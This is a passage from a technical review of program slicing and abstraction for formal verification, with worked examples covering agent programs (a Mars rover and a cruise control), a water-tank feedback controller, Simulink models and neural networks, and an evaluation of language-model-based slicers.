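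Such programs were rare in the benchmark. The combination settled two programs that refinement alone could not, and it failed on 467 that refinement alone could settle. A major reason was the time needed to build dependence graphs, which had a median of 1.3 seconds but exceeded the 15-minute limit for some programs. Lemberger's totals support his more modest claim that slicing is not merely a weaker form of refinement, since slicing alone settled 173 programs that refinement alone could not. They do not support his conclusion that the combination can bring vast improvements in performance.

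### Slicing by language models

A conventional slicer may take minutes to build its graph and needs complete, well-formed code, so several groups have tried to get slices from language models instead. In *SLICEMATE*, Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o in three roles: to propose a slice, to look for missing or unnecessary lines, and to make the corrections. They tested it on 2,000 short programs and 200 larger ones, averaging 2,106 statements, for which people had worked out the correct slices by hand.

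On the short programs, SliceMate found about 95% of the statements that belonged in the slice. On the larger ones, it found 69% for Python and 68% for Java. It produced the exact slice for only 2% of the larger Python programs and 6% of the larger Java programs.

Conventional slicers did worse on the same large programs. Two Java slicers found only 37% and 40% of the required statements, because they often failed to follow dependences from one function or file to another. A dependence graph's guarantees apply only to the code that the tool has included in it.

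In *SLICEFORMER*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model specifically for slicing. It can output only words and symbols that occur in the original program, so it cannot invent variable names, but it can still leave out a necessary line. Its slices matched the reference exactly for 92% of Java programs and 83% of Python programs, compared with 14% and 13% for GPT-5 prompted to reason step by step. The test programs were short, averaging 19 lines in Java and 26 in Python. Conventional slicers produced the reference slices, so a perfect score would only mean that the model's output matched theirs. GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, and a newer one might do considerably better.

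None of these systems guarantees that a slice is complete. SliceMate's "verification agent" is another prompt to GPT-4o and does not prove anything. The same model may also give different answers to the same question, which is why *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) averages each model's results over three runs. A missing line may be tolerable in debugging, where a programmer can go back to the full program, but it can invalidate a safety proof. If the counter program also contained a line that occasionally added 1 to c, and the model left that line out, a checker would prove that c is never 7 in the slice, although it could be 7 in the full program.

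A language model could still be useful for proposing slices if something else checked them. The prover used by Beckert and colleagues takes candidate slices from any source, because the guarantee comes entirely from the check. Machine-written proofs are trustworthy for the same reason. However, Beckert and colleagues have so far reported results only for functions of up to 50 instructions.

### When slicing saves a lot

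In Chalupa and Strejček's experiment, slicing helped most with Linux device drivers and with models generated from families of related software products, such as email systems and lifts. It helped much less with small, handwritten programs for testing verification tools, since these contained little to delete. Sallai and colleagues found the largest reductions in programs with 10 to 15 separate assertions, where they could make a separate slice for each. Verification of one of these programs timed out in every configuration without slicing.

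A small change to the counter program can eliminate the saving. If line 8 read `i = i + total`, the total would affect how soon the loop ends, and so how many times c increases. The slicer would then have to keep lines 3 and 7 and could delete only the print statement. But c would still be even, and the proof that it never equals 7 would be as simple as before.

Slicing can remove only the parts of a program that have no influence on the property, even if the property could be proved with far less of the program. The saving is therefore large only when much of the program has no such influence. This may not be true of an agent program whose rules share the same beliefs, or of a feedback controller whose variables all depend on one another.

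## Slicing an agent program: the Mars rover and the cruise control

An agent program chooses a machine's actions using rules that refer to explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Researchers have used such programs to make top-level decisions in autonomous aircraft, spacecraft and road vehicles, while other software handles details such as image processing. The programs are short and their rules list the facts they depend on, which should make them easy to slice.

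Most agent languages follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which all three terms refer to data structures. A belief is an entry in the program's list of current facts, a desire is an entry in its list of goals, and an intention is a goal for which the program has already selected a plan.

*Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* (Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher, 2019) uses a small cruise control program as its running example. The program, written in the agent language Gwendolen, starts with the goal of being at the speed limit. Each of its nine plans has a trigger, a condition that must hold, and a body of one or more steps.

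| Plan | Trigger | Condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: be at the speed limit | Safe; driver neither accelerating nor braking | Accelerate, then wait |
| 2 | Same goal | Not safe | Wait until safe |
| 3 | Same goal | Driver accelerating | Wait until the driver stops accelerating |
| 4 | Same goal | Driver braking | Wait until the driver stops braking |
| 5 | Car reaches the limit | At the limit; safe; driver neither accelerating nor braking | Maintain speed |
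| 6 | Car is no longer at the limit | Not at the limit; goal not already active | Adopt the goal |
| 7 | Car is no longer safe | Not safe; driver not braking | Brake |
| 8 | Driver starts accelerating | Safe; driver accelerating and not braking | Accelerate |
| 9 | Driver starts braking | Driver braking | Brake |

In Gwendolen, plan 9 reads `+driver_brakes : {B driver_brakes} ← perf(brake)`. The plus sign marks a new belief, `B` a belief to check and `perf` an action. The program tries the plans for a goal in order and runs the first whose condition holds. It keeps trying to reach the speed limit until it believes the car is at that speed.

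The conditions depend on four beliefs that come from sensors: whether the car is at the limit, whether it is safe, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. To verify the program, Winikoff and colleagues let any of these beliefs change at any time, whatever the program has just done, so any of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations can occur at any point in a run. They don't assume that accelerating brings the car to the limit, because it may take a while to have an effect, or have none.

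The property to prove is that the car accelerates only when it believes it is safe:

□(Does car accelerate → Bel car safe)

The box means "at every moment". The formula covers only the program's decisions. If a faulty sensor reports that the car is safe when it isn't, the car may accelerate into danger without violating the property.

### Why ordinary slicers find little to delete

The first work on slicing agent programs used AgentSpeak, an older language with the same kind of plans. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004), in *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*, translated AgentSpeak programs into the input languages of existing model checkers, including SPIN, which has its own slicer. They write that standard slicing techniques are "only partially successful" on multi-agent programs. On their main example, a Mars rover, SPIN's slicer did not reduce the state space at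 all.

The translation probably explains much of this. A translated program keeps an agent's beliefs, goals and half-finished plans in shared data structures, and a claim such as "the rover believes it is in position" becomes a test on those structures. Many plans read and write them, so an ordinary dependence graph is likely to connect the claim even to plans that have nothing to do with that belief. The original AgentSpeak code names each belief separately. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004) report in *Model Checking Rational Agents* that the model checkers' slicers cannot detect the reductions that follow from the meaning of beliefs, desires and intentions, and conclude that a slicer should work directly on the AgentSpeak code.

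GOAL, another agent language, had a similar problem. In *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*, Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012) write that existing reduction techniques "cannot straightforwardly be applied to agents", because the states of an agent program differ too much from those of an ordinary program. They adapted the core definitions behind these techniques and implemented slicing and partial order reduction for GOAL. Partial order reduction avoids exploring different orders of the same steps when the order makes no difference. Because both techniques use the same definitions, running them together takes less computation. In experiments, both techniques performed about as well as such techniques do in conventional model checking.

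### Deleting plans in three stages

The algorithm that Bordini and colleagues designed for AgentSpeak takes the agents' programs, an abstract description of the environment and the property to verify. The property is the slicing criterion, so this is called property-based slicing. The algorithm has three stages:

1. Build a dependence graph of the triggers, conditions and steps of all the plans. A plan's trigger and condition lead to its steps, and a step that posts a goal leads to the plans for that goal. An action leads to the beliefs it can change through the environment, and these lead to the plans they trigger.
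2. Mark the plans that can affect the property. If the property mentions an action, the algorithm marks every plan from which the graph has a path to a step that performs it. If it mentions a belief, the algorithm does the same for steps and environmental changes that add or remove the belief.
3. Delete every unmarked plan. An agent with no plans left drops out of the system.

The algorithm needs different rules for desires and intentions. An agent desires a goal as soon as one of its plans posts that goal, so if the property is only about whether the agent desires the goal, the algorithm can delete every plan for achieving it. An agent intends a goal only if it has an applicable plan, so the algorithm must keep those plans if the property is about intentions.

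A small change in a program can greatly affect the size of its slice. In an abstract example with two agents, the algorithm marks every plan and so deletes none. When Bordini and colleagues change one action in one agent's last plan, only three plans remain after slicing. The original action could influence the other agent through the environment, but the new action could not affect the property being verified.

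The marking is easy to do by hand for the cruise control. Plans 1 and 8 accelerate, and plan 6 posts the goal that triggers plan 1. None of the other six plans leads to acceleration. No plan adds or removes the belief that the car is safe, since only the sensors do that. The slice therefore consists of plans 1, 6 and 8, the same three that Winikoff and colleagues obtained with the old algorithm.

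The three remaining plans use all four beliefs. Plans 1 and 8 depend on whether the car is safe and what the driver is doing, and plan 6 depends on whether the car is at the limit. The slicer deletes two thirds of the plans but leaves all 16 combinations of beliefs.

### What the algorithm guarantees

A sound abstraction has to include every run of the concrete system, but deleting plans removes runs. The slice is therefore useful for verification only if the missing runs don't affect whether the property holds. Bordini and colleagues call a slicing algorithm correct if, for any set of programs, any environment and any property, the property holds for the slice exactly when it holds for the original.

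They outline a proof with one lemma for each basic kind of statement in a property: beliefs, desires, intentions, actions and facts about the environment. The result extends to properties that combine such statements. They assume that the dependence graph is correct and treat messages between agents as changes in the environment.

*Property-based slicing for agent verification* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2009) presents a later version, which guarantees that the slice's state space is stuttering-equivalent to the original's. Two runs are stuttering-equivalent if they become identical once consecutive states that agree on everything in the property are merged. If the rover takes ten irrelevant steps between two relevant ones, the slice may take only two. The property can therefore use "always" and "eventually", but it cannot refer to the very next step.

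### Results for the Mars rover

The rover example comes from a real failure. On its 22nd day on Mars, the Sojourner rover was supposed to place a spectrometer arm on a rock, but it had stopped in the wrong position. It collected no useful data and could not return to that rock.

Bordini and colleagues wrote an AgentSpeak program with 25 plans for a more flexible rover. The rover checks its position before using its arm, gives priority to rocks with green patches, and must send its data to Earth before it runs out of energy. They stress that planning for a real rover is far more complicated. They sliced the program for two properties and checked it with SPIN before and after.

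| Property | Plans deleted | Time saved | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the rover places the arm on a rock, it believes it is correctly positioned | Four plans for sending data to Earth | 25.6% | 33% |
| Whenever the rover intends to send its remaining data, it eventually has no data that it has not recorded as sent | One plan for reacting to ordinary new targets | About 26% | 21% |

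Slicing saves time in a different way for each property, and for the first it shortens runs. Bordini and colleagues consider a rover that cannot react to new targets or to sunset, so it works on only one task at a time. The rover sends its data after using the arm, so the details of sending cannot affect whether it placed the arm correctly.

For the second property, the slice removes a source of parallel tasks. While the rover sends its data, it may notice one new target after another, and each can start a second task. The model checker has to explore the ways the two tasks can interleave, so one plan out of 25 can account for about a quarter of the checking time.

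Bordini and colleagues report average savings of 26% in time and memory on a variation of the rover program. The largest saving is a 61% cut in run time for one property, which Winikoff and colleagues cite from the 2009 study and which makes the check about 2.6 times as fast. But a new belief that can change at any time can double the number of states, so adding two such beliefs could cancel even that saving.

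Winikoff and colleagues also point out that the earlier team did not implement the algorithm and did all its slicing by hand. This doesn't affect the measured savings, but slicing by hand can introduce mistakes that the algorithm wouldn't.

### Slicing inside plans

Winikoff and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the old algorithm. It ignores the order in which the program tries plans and runs steps, including what happens when a step fails. It also ignores the program's initial goals, so it may keep plans that those goals can never lead to. Finally, it considers only which beliefs, goals and actions a property mentions, not how the property combines them.

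Suppose one plan checks a belief p and then performs an action that matters to the property, and another plan deletes p. The old algorithm keeps the second plan because it could prevent the action. If the second plan can never run before the first, it has no effect on the action and a slicer could remove it. The old graph cannot show this because it does not record the order of steps.

Their own method corrects the first two weaknesses. It needs some preparation, because Gwendolen has features that the old algorithm did not clearly cover. For example, the condition in plan 6 checks whether a goal is active. Winikoff and colleagues add a belief that records this, so that every change to the goal becomes an explicit step in the program. The method itself has four steps:

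1. Build a graph that follows the order of execution. Each step leads to the next, and a step that posts a goal leads to the plans for it, whose last steps lead back to where the program left off. The goal leads only to the first of its plans. If that plan's condition fails, or one of its steps does, an edge leads to the next plan. Other edges connect a step that changes a belief to later conditions that check it.
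2. Remove everything that the program cannot reach from its initial goals or from a change in the environment.
3. Mark the steps that affect the property directly, such as the accelerate action. Then mark steps that change a belief on which the route to a marked step depends, and steps that set off a plan leading to one.
4. Replace every unmarked step with "skip", a step that does nothing, and simplify. For example, the method removes a skip next to another step, and deletes a plan if it responds to a change in the environment by doing nothing.

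In the cruise control, the third step marks the accelerate actions in plans 1 and 8 and the step in plan 6 that adopts the goal. Braking and maintaining speed do not change any belief in this model, so both become skips. Plans 5, 7 and 9 then do nothing when the environment changes, so the method deletes them. The slice can no longer brake, which is acceptable because the property concerns only when the car accelerates.

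The waits in plans 2, 3 and 4 also become skips, but the method keeps the empty plans. Without them, the program could have the goal of reaching the speed limit but no applicable plan, and Gwendolen would then go into a tight loop in which it stops reading its sensors.

The old slice has no such protection, because plan 1 is its only plan for the goal. If the car is not safe when the program tries plan 1, the program gets stuck and never detects that the car has become safe. The slice therefore lacks runs in which the car starts out unsafe and accelerates later, so checking the slice would miss a violation that occurred only in such runs. Winikoff and colleagues call the old method "overly eager" to delete essential plans. They add that few BDI languages behave this way, so the earlier team may never have encountered the problem. The 2004 proof outline is for AgentSpeak, so its conclusion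 does not automatically hold for Gwendolen.

The new method assumes that the environment does not depend on how many actions the program performs. Removing a skip is safe only under this condition. If the environment contained a counter that increased with every action, a slice with fewer actions would leave the counter at a different value. The model of the car meets the condition because the four beliefs can change at any time, regardless of past actions.

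### Results for the cruise control and the satellites

Winikoff and colleagues tested both methods on the cruise control and on a larger Gwendolen program that controls the positions of a group of satellites in low Earth orbit. For the satellites, the property was that if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is maintaining its position or that it has a broken thruster.

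| Program | Version | Plans | States | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Original | 9 | Not reported | 12.388 s |
| Cruise control | Old slice | 3 | Not reported | 5.116 s |
| Cruise control | New slice | 6 | Not reported | 5.26 s |
| Satellites | Original | 35 | 117,554 | About 38 min |
| Satellites | Old slice | 24 | Not reported | No improvement |
| Satellites | New slice | 24 | 67,670 | About 27 min |

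The number of plans is a poor guide to verification time. The new slice of the cruise control has twice as many plans as the old one but takes only 3% longer to check. The old method deleted 11 of the 35 satellite plans without any improvement in performance. The new method also left 24 plans but removed parts of them, which reduced the number of states by 42% and the time by about 29%.

On the cruise control, both methods cut the verification time by almost 60%. The old method's slice was slightly faster to verify, but it can get stuck in a loop, so the checker may have had fewer runs to examine. The new method's time of 5.26 seconds is therefore more trustworthy.

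Two programs with one property each are not much evidence. Winikoff and colleagues chose the cruise control because it was simpler than other verified Gwendolen programs, and the satellites to represent larger ones. But few verified Gwendolen programs existed. They automated the construction of the graph, the search for unreachable parts and the marking, but did the preparation and the final simplification by hand. The times in the table are for model checking and do not include the work of producing the slices.

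The new method also has no correctness proof. Winikoff and colleagues explain why each step should preserve the result, which they call a sketch of "correctness by construction", but leave a formal statement and proof to future work. They also do not fully define the edges between beliefs and conditions.

The missing proof matters little for these two programs, because the originals were small enough to verify too. It matters more for a program that can be verified only after slicing. Replaying reported violations on the original program would still expose false alarms, but it would not reveal a violation that went unreported because the slicer had deleted the plan that causes it.

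### How much of the cruise control the proof needs

The remaining weakness is that neither method considers how a property combines its parts, and this matters a lot in this example. The property is that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is safe. The car accelerates only in plans 1 and 8. Accelerating is the first step of both plans, and both check that the car is safe before they start. If the program cannot lose this belief between the check and the action, these two plans are enough to prove the property.

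Winikoff and colleagues describe this pattern in general terms and call it special but not unusual. If an action occurs only as the first step of plans that check a belief, no other plan matters to the property that the action requires the belief. The rover's first property has the same form. In the sample code that Bordini and colleagues published, the plan that places the spectrometer arm begins by checking that the rover is correctly positioned.

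Even a slice with only plans 1 and 8 would keep the two beliefs about the driver, because they affect whether the car accelerates, but the proof doesn't need them. An abstraction could track only whether the car is safe, and let each condition on the other three beliefs be either true or false. The car might then accelerate while the driver is braking, which the real program would never do. But it would still accelerate only when it believes it is safe, so the property holds. The abstraction includes every run of the original program, and it has two combinations of beliefs instead of 16.

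### The claim that slicing does not transfer

Bordini et al. and Jongmans et al. say that standard slicing techniques do not work well on agent programs without changes. Both groups then adapt slicing to agents and report savings. No study of agent programs claims that slicing fails on simple controllers that do not learn.

*A Formal Verification Approach to Safeguard Controller Variables from Single Event Upset* (2025) comes closer to the stronger claim, though it argues that slices are too large, not that they are useless. It uses model checking to identify the variables that are critical to a controller's safety. (A single event upset is a change in a stored value caused by a particle such as a cosmic ray.) Its related work section argues that slicers tend to keep variables that do not affect a program's behaviour. It concludes that, despite recent improvements in slicing, the problem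 of finding the variables that are really critical to correctness, especially to a controller's safety properties, remains unsolved.

The cruise control is evidence against the stronger claim. It is a simple controller that does not learn, and slicing more than halved its verification time. It also illustrates the weaker claim, since both slices kept all four beliefs although the proof needs only one.

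In 2020, Fisher and colleagues still listed scaling to larger and more complex systems as an open research question, along with verifying systems that use machine learning. Their list of research challenges does not mention slicing, although Michael Fisher knew of the technique, having by then co-authored both the AgentSpeak and the Gwendolen work.

Some of the saving on the cruise control also depends on how Winikoff and colleagues model the environment. In their model, braking has no effect on whether the car is safe, so a slicer can delete the plans that brake. The 2004 algorithm is more conservative about beliefs that can change on their own, and adds an edge from every action to each such change. Braking and maintaining speed could then both affect whether the car is safe, and the old slice would grow from three plans to six, leaving out only the three plans that just wait.

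In a real car, braking does affect safety. The more closely a model connects a controller's actions to what the controller senses afterwards, the less a slicer can delete. The cruise-control program also contains no arithmetic. It decides whether to accelerate, brake or maintain speed, while other software, which neither method sliced, handles the numerical control of the engine and brakes.

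## Slicing a feedback controller: a worked example

A feedback controller is harder to slice than a rule-based program, because it changes the quantity it measures. Suppose a controller has to keep the water in a tank near a mark. The water level is x metres above the mark, or below it if x is negative. The sensor readings are noisy, so the controller smooths them by setting f to the average of the previous f and the latest reading. At each step it lowers the level by a tenth of f, or raises it if f is negative. It also adds each reading to a running total for a log.

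```
x = any value from -0.4 to 0.4
f = 0
log = 0
repeat for ever:
    assert -1 <= x <= 1
    log = log + x
    x, f = x - 0.1*f, 0.5*f + 0.5*x
```

This loop involves no learning. The last line computes both new values from the old ones. The claim is that the water level always stays within a metre of the mark.

A slicer that works backward from the assertion reaches x, then f, because the new x depends on f, and then x again, because the new f depends on x. Neither x nor f depends on the log, so the slicer deletes it, which removes one of the three variables but leaves the entire control problem. Slicing on f instead gives the same result.

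### Bounding each variable separately

With x and f both still there, the verifier needs another kind of abstraction. An obvious one keeps a range for each variable and forgets everything else. If |x| ≤ X and |f| ≤ F at one step, then at the next step

|x| ≤ X + 0.1F and |f| ≤ 0.5F + 0.5X.

The minus sign in the program becomes a plus here because the ranges allow x to be at its highest while f is at its lowest. The bounds start at X = 0.4 and F = 0, and the bound on x keeps growing after the first step.

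| Step | Largest real value of \|x\| | Bound on \|x\| | Bound on \|f\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 13 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At step 13 the bound on x exceeds 1 and the checker reports a violation. This is a false alarm, since the actual water level is within ten centimetres of the mark by then.

Choosing different ranges doesn't help. A pair of ranges is an invariant only if no step leads out of them. So f must not be negative when x is at the top of its range, or x would rise further, and f must not be positive when x is at the bottom. But separate ranges allow any value of f to occur with any value of x, so f would have to be 0 at all times, and then x would have to be 0 as well.

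### A relation between the variables

The ranges lose the fact that f follows x. If the level stays high, f becomes high too, and the controller drains the tank. To keep this fact, consider a weighted difference x − af, where a is a number still to be chosen. One step turns it into

(x − 0.1f) − a(0.5f + 0.5x) = (1 − 0.5a)x − (0.1 + 0.5a)f.

The result is a multiple of x − af if 0.1 + 0.5a = a(1 − 0.5a), which simplifies to a² − a + 0.2 = 0. The solutions are about 0.276 and 0.724, and the multiple is 1 − 0.5a. So there are two quantities, p = x − 0.276f and q = x − 0.724f, that change independently:

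p' = 0.862p and q' = 0.638q.

Both p and q shrink in magnitude at every step, each regardless of the other's value. Since f starts at 0, both start equal to x, so they begin between −0.4 and 0.4 and stay there. Solving the two definitions for x gives x = 1.618p − 0.618q. So |x| is at most 1.618 × 0.4 + 0.618 × 0.4, or about 0.894, and the claim holds.

This proof also uses ranges, but for p and q instead of x and f. On a plot of x against f, the two ranges enclose a slanted parallelogram. Such an invariant is called relational because it restricts combinations of values, not just each variable by itself. Deleting variables could not have produced it, because a slicer chooses which variables to keep and this proof needs both x and f. The proof drops their exact values instead.

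The weights above are rounded (the exact ones are (5 ± √5)/10), and a real computer rounds as well. Even if each step adds an error of up to 0.005 to both x and f, the water still stays within 0.99 metres of the mark. Old errors in p and q shrink as new ones arrive, so the total error in p never exceeds about seven times the error from one step, and in q about three times.

A grid would also work because of the same margin. If each cell is 0.005 wide in both directions, moving between two points in a cell is a disturbance of at most 0.005, so no abstract run reaches a bad cell. However, the checker may have to visit almost 70,000 cells, whereas the parallelogram is a single abstract state. A grid is manageable with two variables but would be a problem with the drone's twelve.

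### Dependence clusters

In the tank, x and f form a small dependence cluster, a maximal set of program components that all depend on one another (Binkley, 2008, *Dependence Cluster Causes*). A slice that contains one member of a cluster must contain them all. Binkley warns that programmers and analysis tools can cope with large clusters in small programs but struggle more as programs grow.

Large clusters are common in ordinary software. David Binkley and Mark Harman found that they can contain 80% or more of a program. In *Coherent Clusters in Source Code*, Islam, Krinke and colleagues looked for a stricter kind, in which all the statements depend on the same set of statements and affect the same set. Of the 30 programs they studied, 23 had such a cluster containing at least a tenth of the program.

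The average slice size of about 30% that Sallai and colleagues cite is a poor predictor for any one program. If a cluster contains 80% of the code, a slice on any statement in it keeps at least 80%.

These studies measured general software, where mutual dependence can arise from shared variables and functions that call each other. They don't show how large the clusters in control code are. But a feedback controller has a cluster by design, because it has to respond to the effects of its own actions.

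### Slicing Simulink models

Much control software begins as a Simulink diagram. Engineers draw a controller as blocks joined by lines, and a code generator turns the diagram into a program. *Software engineering practices and Simulink* (Pantelic, Postma and colleagues, 2017) reports that a major part of the code in modern cars comes from such diagrams.

The lines in a Simulink diagram show most data dependences, but not all. A block can write to a data store, Simulink's equivalent of a variable, and a block elsewhere can read it without a line between them. *Slicing MATLAB Simulink models* (Reicherdt and Glesner, 2012) presents a method that follows both data and control dependences. According to *A Toolset for Simulink*, it was the only comprehensive method at the time. Pantelic and colleagues built a slicer that also follows dependences through data stores, and used it on automotive models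 of 3,671 to 73,044 blocks.

One of their examples is part of the gear selection in a hybrid car. The slicer showed that the logic for gear 1 depends on the logic for gear 2, which writes to a data store that the logic for gear 1 reads. An engineer rearranging the inputs for gears 2 to 5 might not expect the change to affect gear 1, because its condition doesn't use those inputs.

When a model contains feedback, the slicer follows the loop once and keeps every block on it. *Simulink Fault Localization* (Liu, Lucia and colleagues, 2015) describes this step in a debugging method tested on three engine and gearbox models, all with feedback loops. The method then narrows each slice to the blocks that contributed to an output in a given test. In a fragment of 20 blocks that calculates the pressure and temperature of compressed air, 13 blocks contributed to the pressure in at least one of four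 tests, and 13 to the temperature. The narrower slices help in finding a fault, but they cannot support a proof, because a slice based on four tests may omit blocks that matter in a fifth.

MathWorks notes in the documentation for its Simulink slicer that feedback paths "create wide dependencies". It suggests marking exclusion points, which are blocks where the slicer stops tracing dependencies. This makes the diagram easier to read, but a proof also needs a replacement for the part that was cut off. The tank example shows how much the proof depends on the choice of replacement.

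Suppose we cut the loop at f. If f may take any value, the water can leave the permitted range in one step. Bounding f is not enough either. In the real loop |f| never exceeds 0.345, but if we assume only that f lies between −0.35 and 0.35, it could be −0.35 at every step. The level would then rise by 0.035 metres per step and pass the limit at step 18.

Replacing f with a constant is worse, because it can make a false claim provable. With f fixed at 0, the program reduces to x' = x and the claim is trivially true. The same proof would work for a controller that overreacts by subtracting 1.2f instead of 0.1f, although from a start of 0.4 the real water would swing further and further from the mark and be more than a metre away at step 21.

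*Requirements-driven Slicing of Simulink Models Using LLMs* (2024) uses constants in this way. A language model chooses the blocks that seem necessary for a requirement, and the tool sets each input left unconnected to its value in one randomly chosen test. MathWorks instead isolates the controller of a fuel system and feeds it inputs recorded from a simulation of the closed loop. Both methods produce a smaller model to test, and the recorded inputs are at least realistic. But neither the constants nor the recorded inputs change if someone changes the controller, so neither method shows that the loop is safe.

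### Which variables a controller's safety depends on

*A Formal Verification Approach to Safeguard Controller Variables from Single Event Upset* measures how many irrelevant variables an ordinary slicer keeps in three small C programs. For each variable left after slicing, a model checker tests if flipping one of its bits, at any point where the program uses it, can change whether the safety property holds.

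| Program | Lines | Variables | Kept by slicing | Dropped by model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with a bounded output | 30 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Temperature control | 45 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Fan speed control | 45 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In the first program, the output must not exceed 10. The output starts at 4, and if an input x is 10 or less, it goes up by one in each of seven rounds and reaches 11. A second input, y, affects the output only when x is above 10, and in that case the output never exceeds 10. The slicer keeps y because it affects the output, even though y has no effect on whether the output exceeds 10.

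Three programs of this size are weak evidence about industrial controllers, and only the first is built like a control loop. The model checker also searches only a limited number of steps, which is enough for a loop of seven rounds but not for a controller that runs indefinitely.

The tank is difficult for a different reason. A large enough error in either x or f would push the water past the limit, so this method would rightly keep both. Even a slicer that removed every irrelevant variable would therefore leave the whole loop to verify.

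### Control software outside the loop

Slicing can still be useful for control software, because much of that software does not implement feedback. A car's controller also has code for starting up and shutting down, changing modes, checking its own hardware and recording faults. *Model Checking with Program Slicing Based on Variable Dependence Graphs* (Matsubara, Sakurai and colleagues, 2013) shows how much a slicer can remove when the property being checked concerns one of these parts.

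Engineers at Hitachi were investigating a car controller that had reported a fault in a working power chip during a long test. Ordinary testing could not reproduce the problem. They sliced the source code, which was about 130,000 lines long, on the variable that held the diagnosis result. The final software model had about 600 lines.

The slicer produced only part of that reduction. The engineers also moved the boundary of the model by hand, leaving out the driver that communicates with the chip because they had already checked it separately and found no defect. They wrote a simple model of what lay outside the boundary, in which the power could fail suddenly.

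The model checker found a defect that the engineers confirmed could happen in the actual controller. If the power dropped at a particular moment, the diagnosis stopped but the chip kept changing state, so the software's record of the chip was wrong when the power came back.

In a second trial, on 94,000 lines of code, tools for slicing and for converting C into the model checker's language cut the total work by 35%. Almost all of the savings came from building the model, testing it and reading the counterexamples. Little came from computing time, because checking the two properties took 0.2% of the total effort with or without the tools. The same person did the job first without the tools and then with them, so familiarity may account for part of the gain, although Matsubara and colleagues counted no saving on steps where the tools should make no difference.

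The slicer ignores calls through function pointers and assumes that each pointer refers to only one variable. It can therefore miss dependences, so it is better suited to finding defects than to proving safety.

Mode logic seems to slice about as well as ordinary code. Engineers often write it as a state machine, with a state for each mode and conditions for moving between them. Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues, in *Amorphous Slicing of Extended Finite State Machines*, sliced ten state machines with variables, some of them industrial, and the average slice was 35% of the machine. (This was for the version that ignores endless loops, so a proof based on it carries the risk of false alarms described earlier.)

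### Checking for cycles first

A practitioner can estimate what slicing will save before building a model by finding the groups of mutually dependent nodes in the dependence graph. Standard algorithms do this in time proportional to the size of the graph. Collapsing each group into a single node leaves a graph with no cycles. The slice consists of the group containing the property's variable and every group with a path to it. If one of the groups in the slice contains most of the program, slicing will save little. Choosing another variable in the property's group will give the same slice.

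The graph must include the physical system. In the tank, the controller's code only reads x from a sensor and contains no assignment showing that draining water changes the next reading. A graph of the code alone therefore has no cycle joining x and f, because the feedback passes through the water. Before looking for cycles, one should add an edge from each command to every sensor reading it can affect. Otherwise the slice may look small only because the model leaves out the feedback. That omission was part of the reason the cruise control sliced so well.

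The direction of the edges matters too. The log reads the loop but does not influence it, so the slicer can delete the log when the claim is about the water level. If the claim is that the log never overflows, the slicer must keep both the log and the whole loop. Claims about diagnostic code often require the loop as well, because that code monitors the signals the controller acts on. Slicing alone cannot remove the loop in these cases, so an engineer who wants a small model has to cut it, as the Hitachi team did with the driver, and justify whatever replaces the missing part.

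Some claims are easy to prove even when the cycle is large. If the last block before the tank's valve limits every command to a fixed range, that block is enough to prove that the command stays in range, and the verifier can let everything before it take arbitrary values. A claim about the water level is harder to prove because the level depends on how the controller responds to the effects of its earlier commands. To prove such a claim, the verifier should keep the loop's variables together and look for a relation between them.

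## Abstracting a neural network when nothing can be sliced away

A feedback controller is hard to slice because its variables depend on one another in a cycle. Many neural networks have no cycles, since values pass through them in one direction, layer by layer, but slicing removes even less from them because their parts are densely connected.

Each artificial neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a fully connected network, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. A slicer working backward from one output therefore reaches every neuron in the last hidden layer, then every neuron in each earlier layer, so it can delete only the other outputs.

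Slicing removes little from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that tell an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and five outputs, each of which scores one possible piece of advice. A slice on one output keeps 306 of the 310 neurons. The system gives the advice with the lowest score, so a claim about its advice involves all five outputs, and a slice for that claim keeps every neuron.

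### Slices based on sample inputs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, acknowledge that each output "is affected by almost all neurons in the model". They therefore give slicing a different meaning. Their slice keeps the neurons that contribute most to an output on a chosen set of sample inputs, and their tool, NNSlicer, finds it in three phases:

1. It runs the network on all the training data and records each neuron's average value.
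2. It runs the network on the chosen samples and records how far each neuron departs from its average.
3. It works backwards from the output, calculates how much each earlier neuron contributed to that departure, and keeps those with the larger contributions.

Zhang and colleagues used such slices to detect images altered to mislead a network. Their detector caught all the altered images, with a precision of 0.83. They also cut networks down to a few categories of image, and the smaller networks kept an accuracy above 80% without retraining.

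But the slice says nothing certain about other inputs. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y = relu(a + 2b) + relu(2a + b) + 10·relu(a + b − 1.5).

If a + b is at most 1.5 in all the data, the third neuron is always 0, so it never differs from its average and the slice drops it. The two remaining neurons never add up to more than 6, but the original network outputs 11 when a and b are both 1.

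### Merging neurons

A sound abstraction of a network can combine neurons instead of deleting them. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes how to merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output stays under a limit for every permitted input, so does the original's.

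Without its third neuron, the network above computes y = relu(a + 2b) + relu(2a + b), and its largest output is 6. We can merge the two remaining neurons by taking the larger of their weights on each incoming connection (2 for a and 2 for b) and adding their outgoing weights (1 + 1 = 2). The merged network computes 2·relu(2a + 2b), and its largest output is 8. Its output is never below the original network's, because each original neuron is at most relu(2a + 2b).

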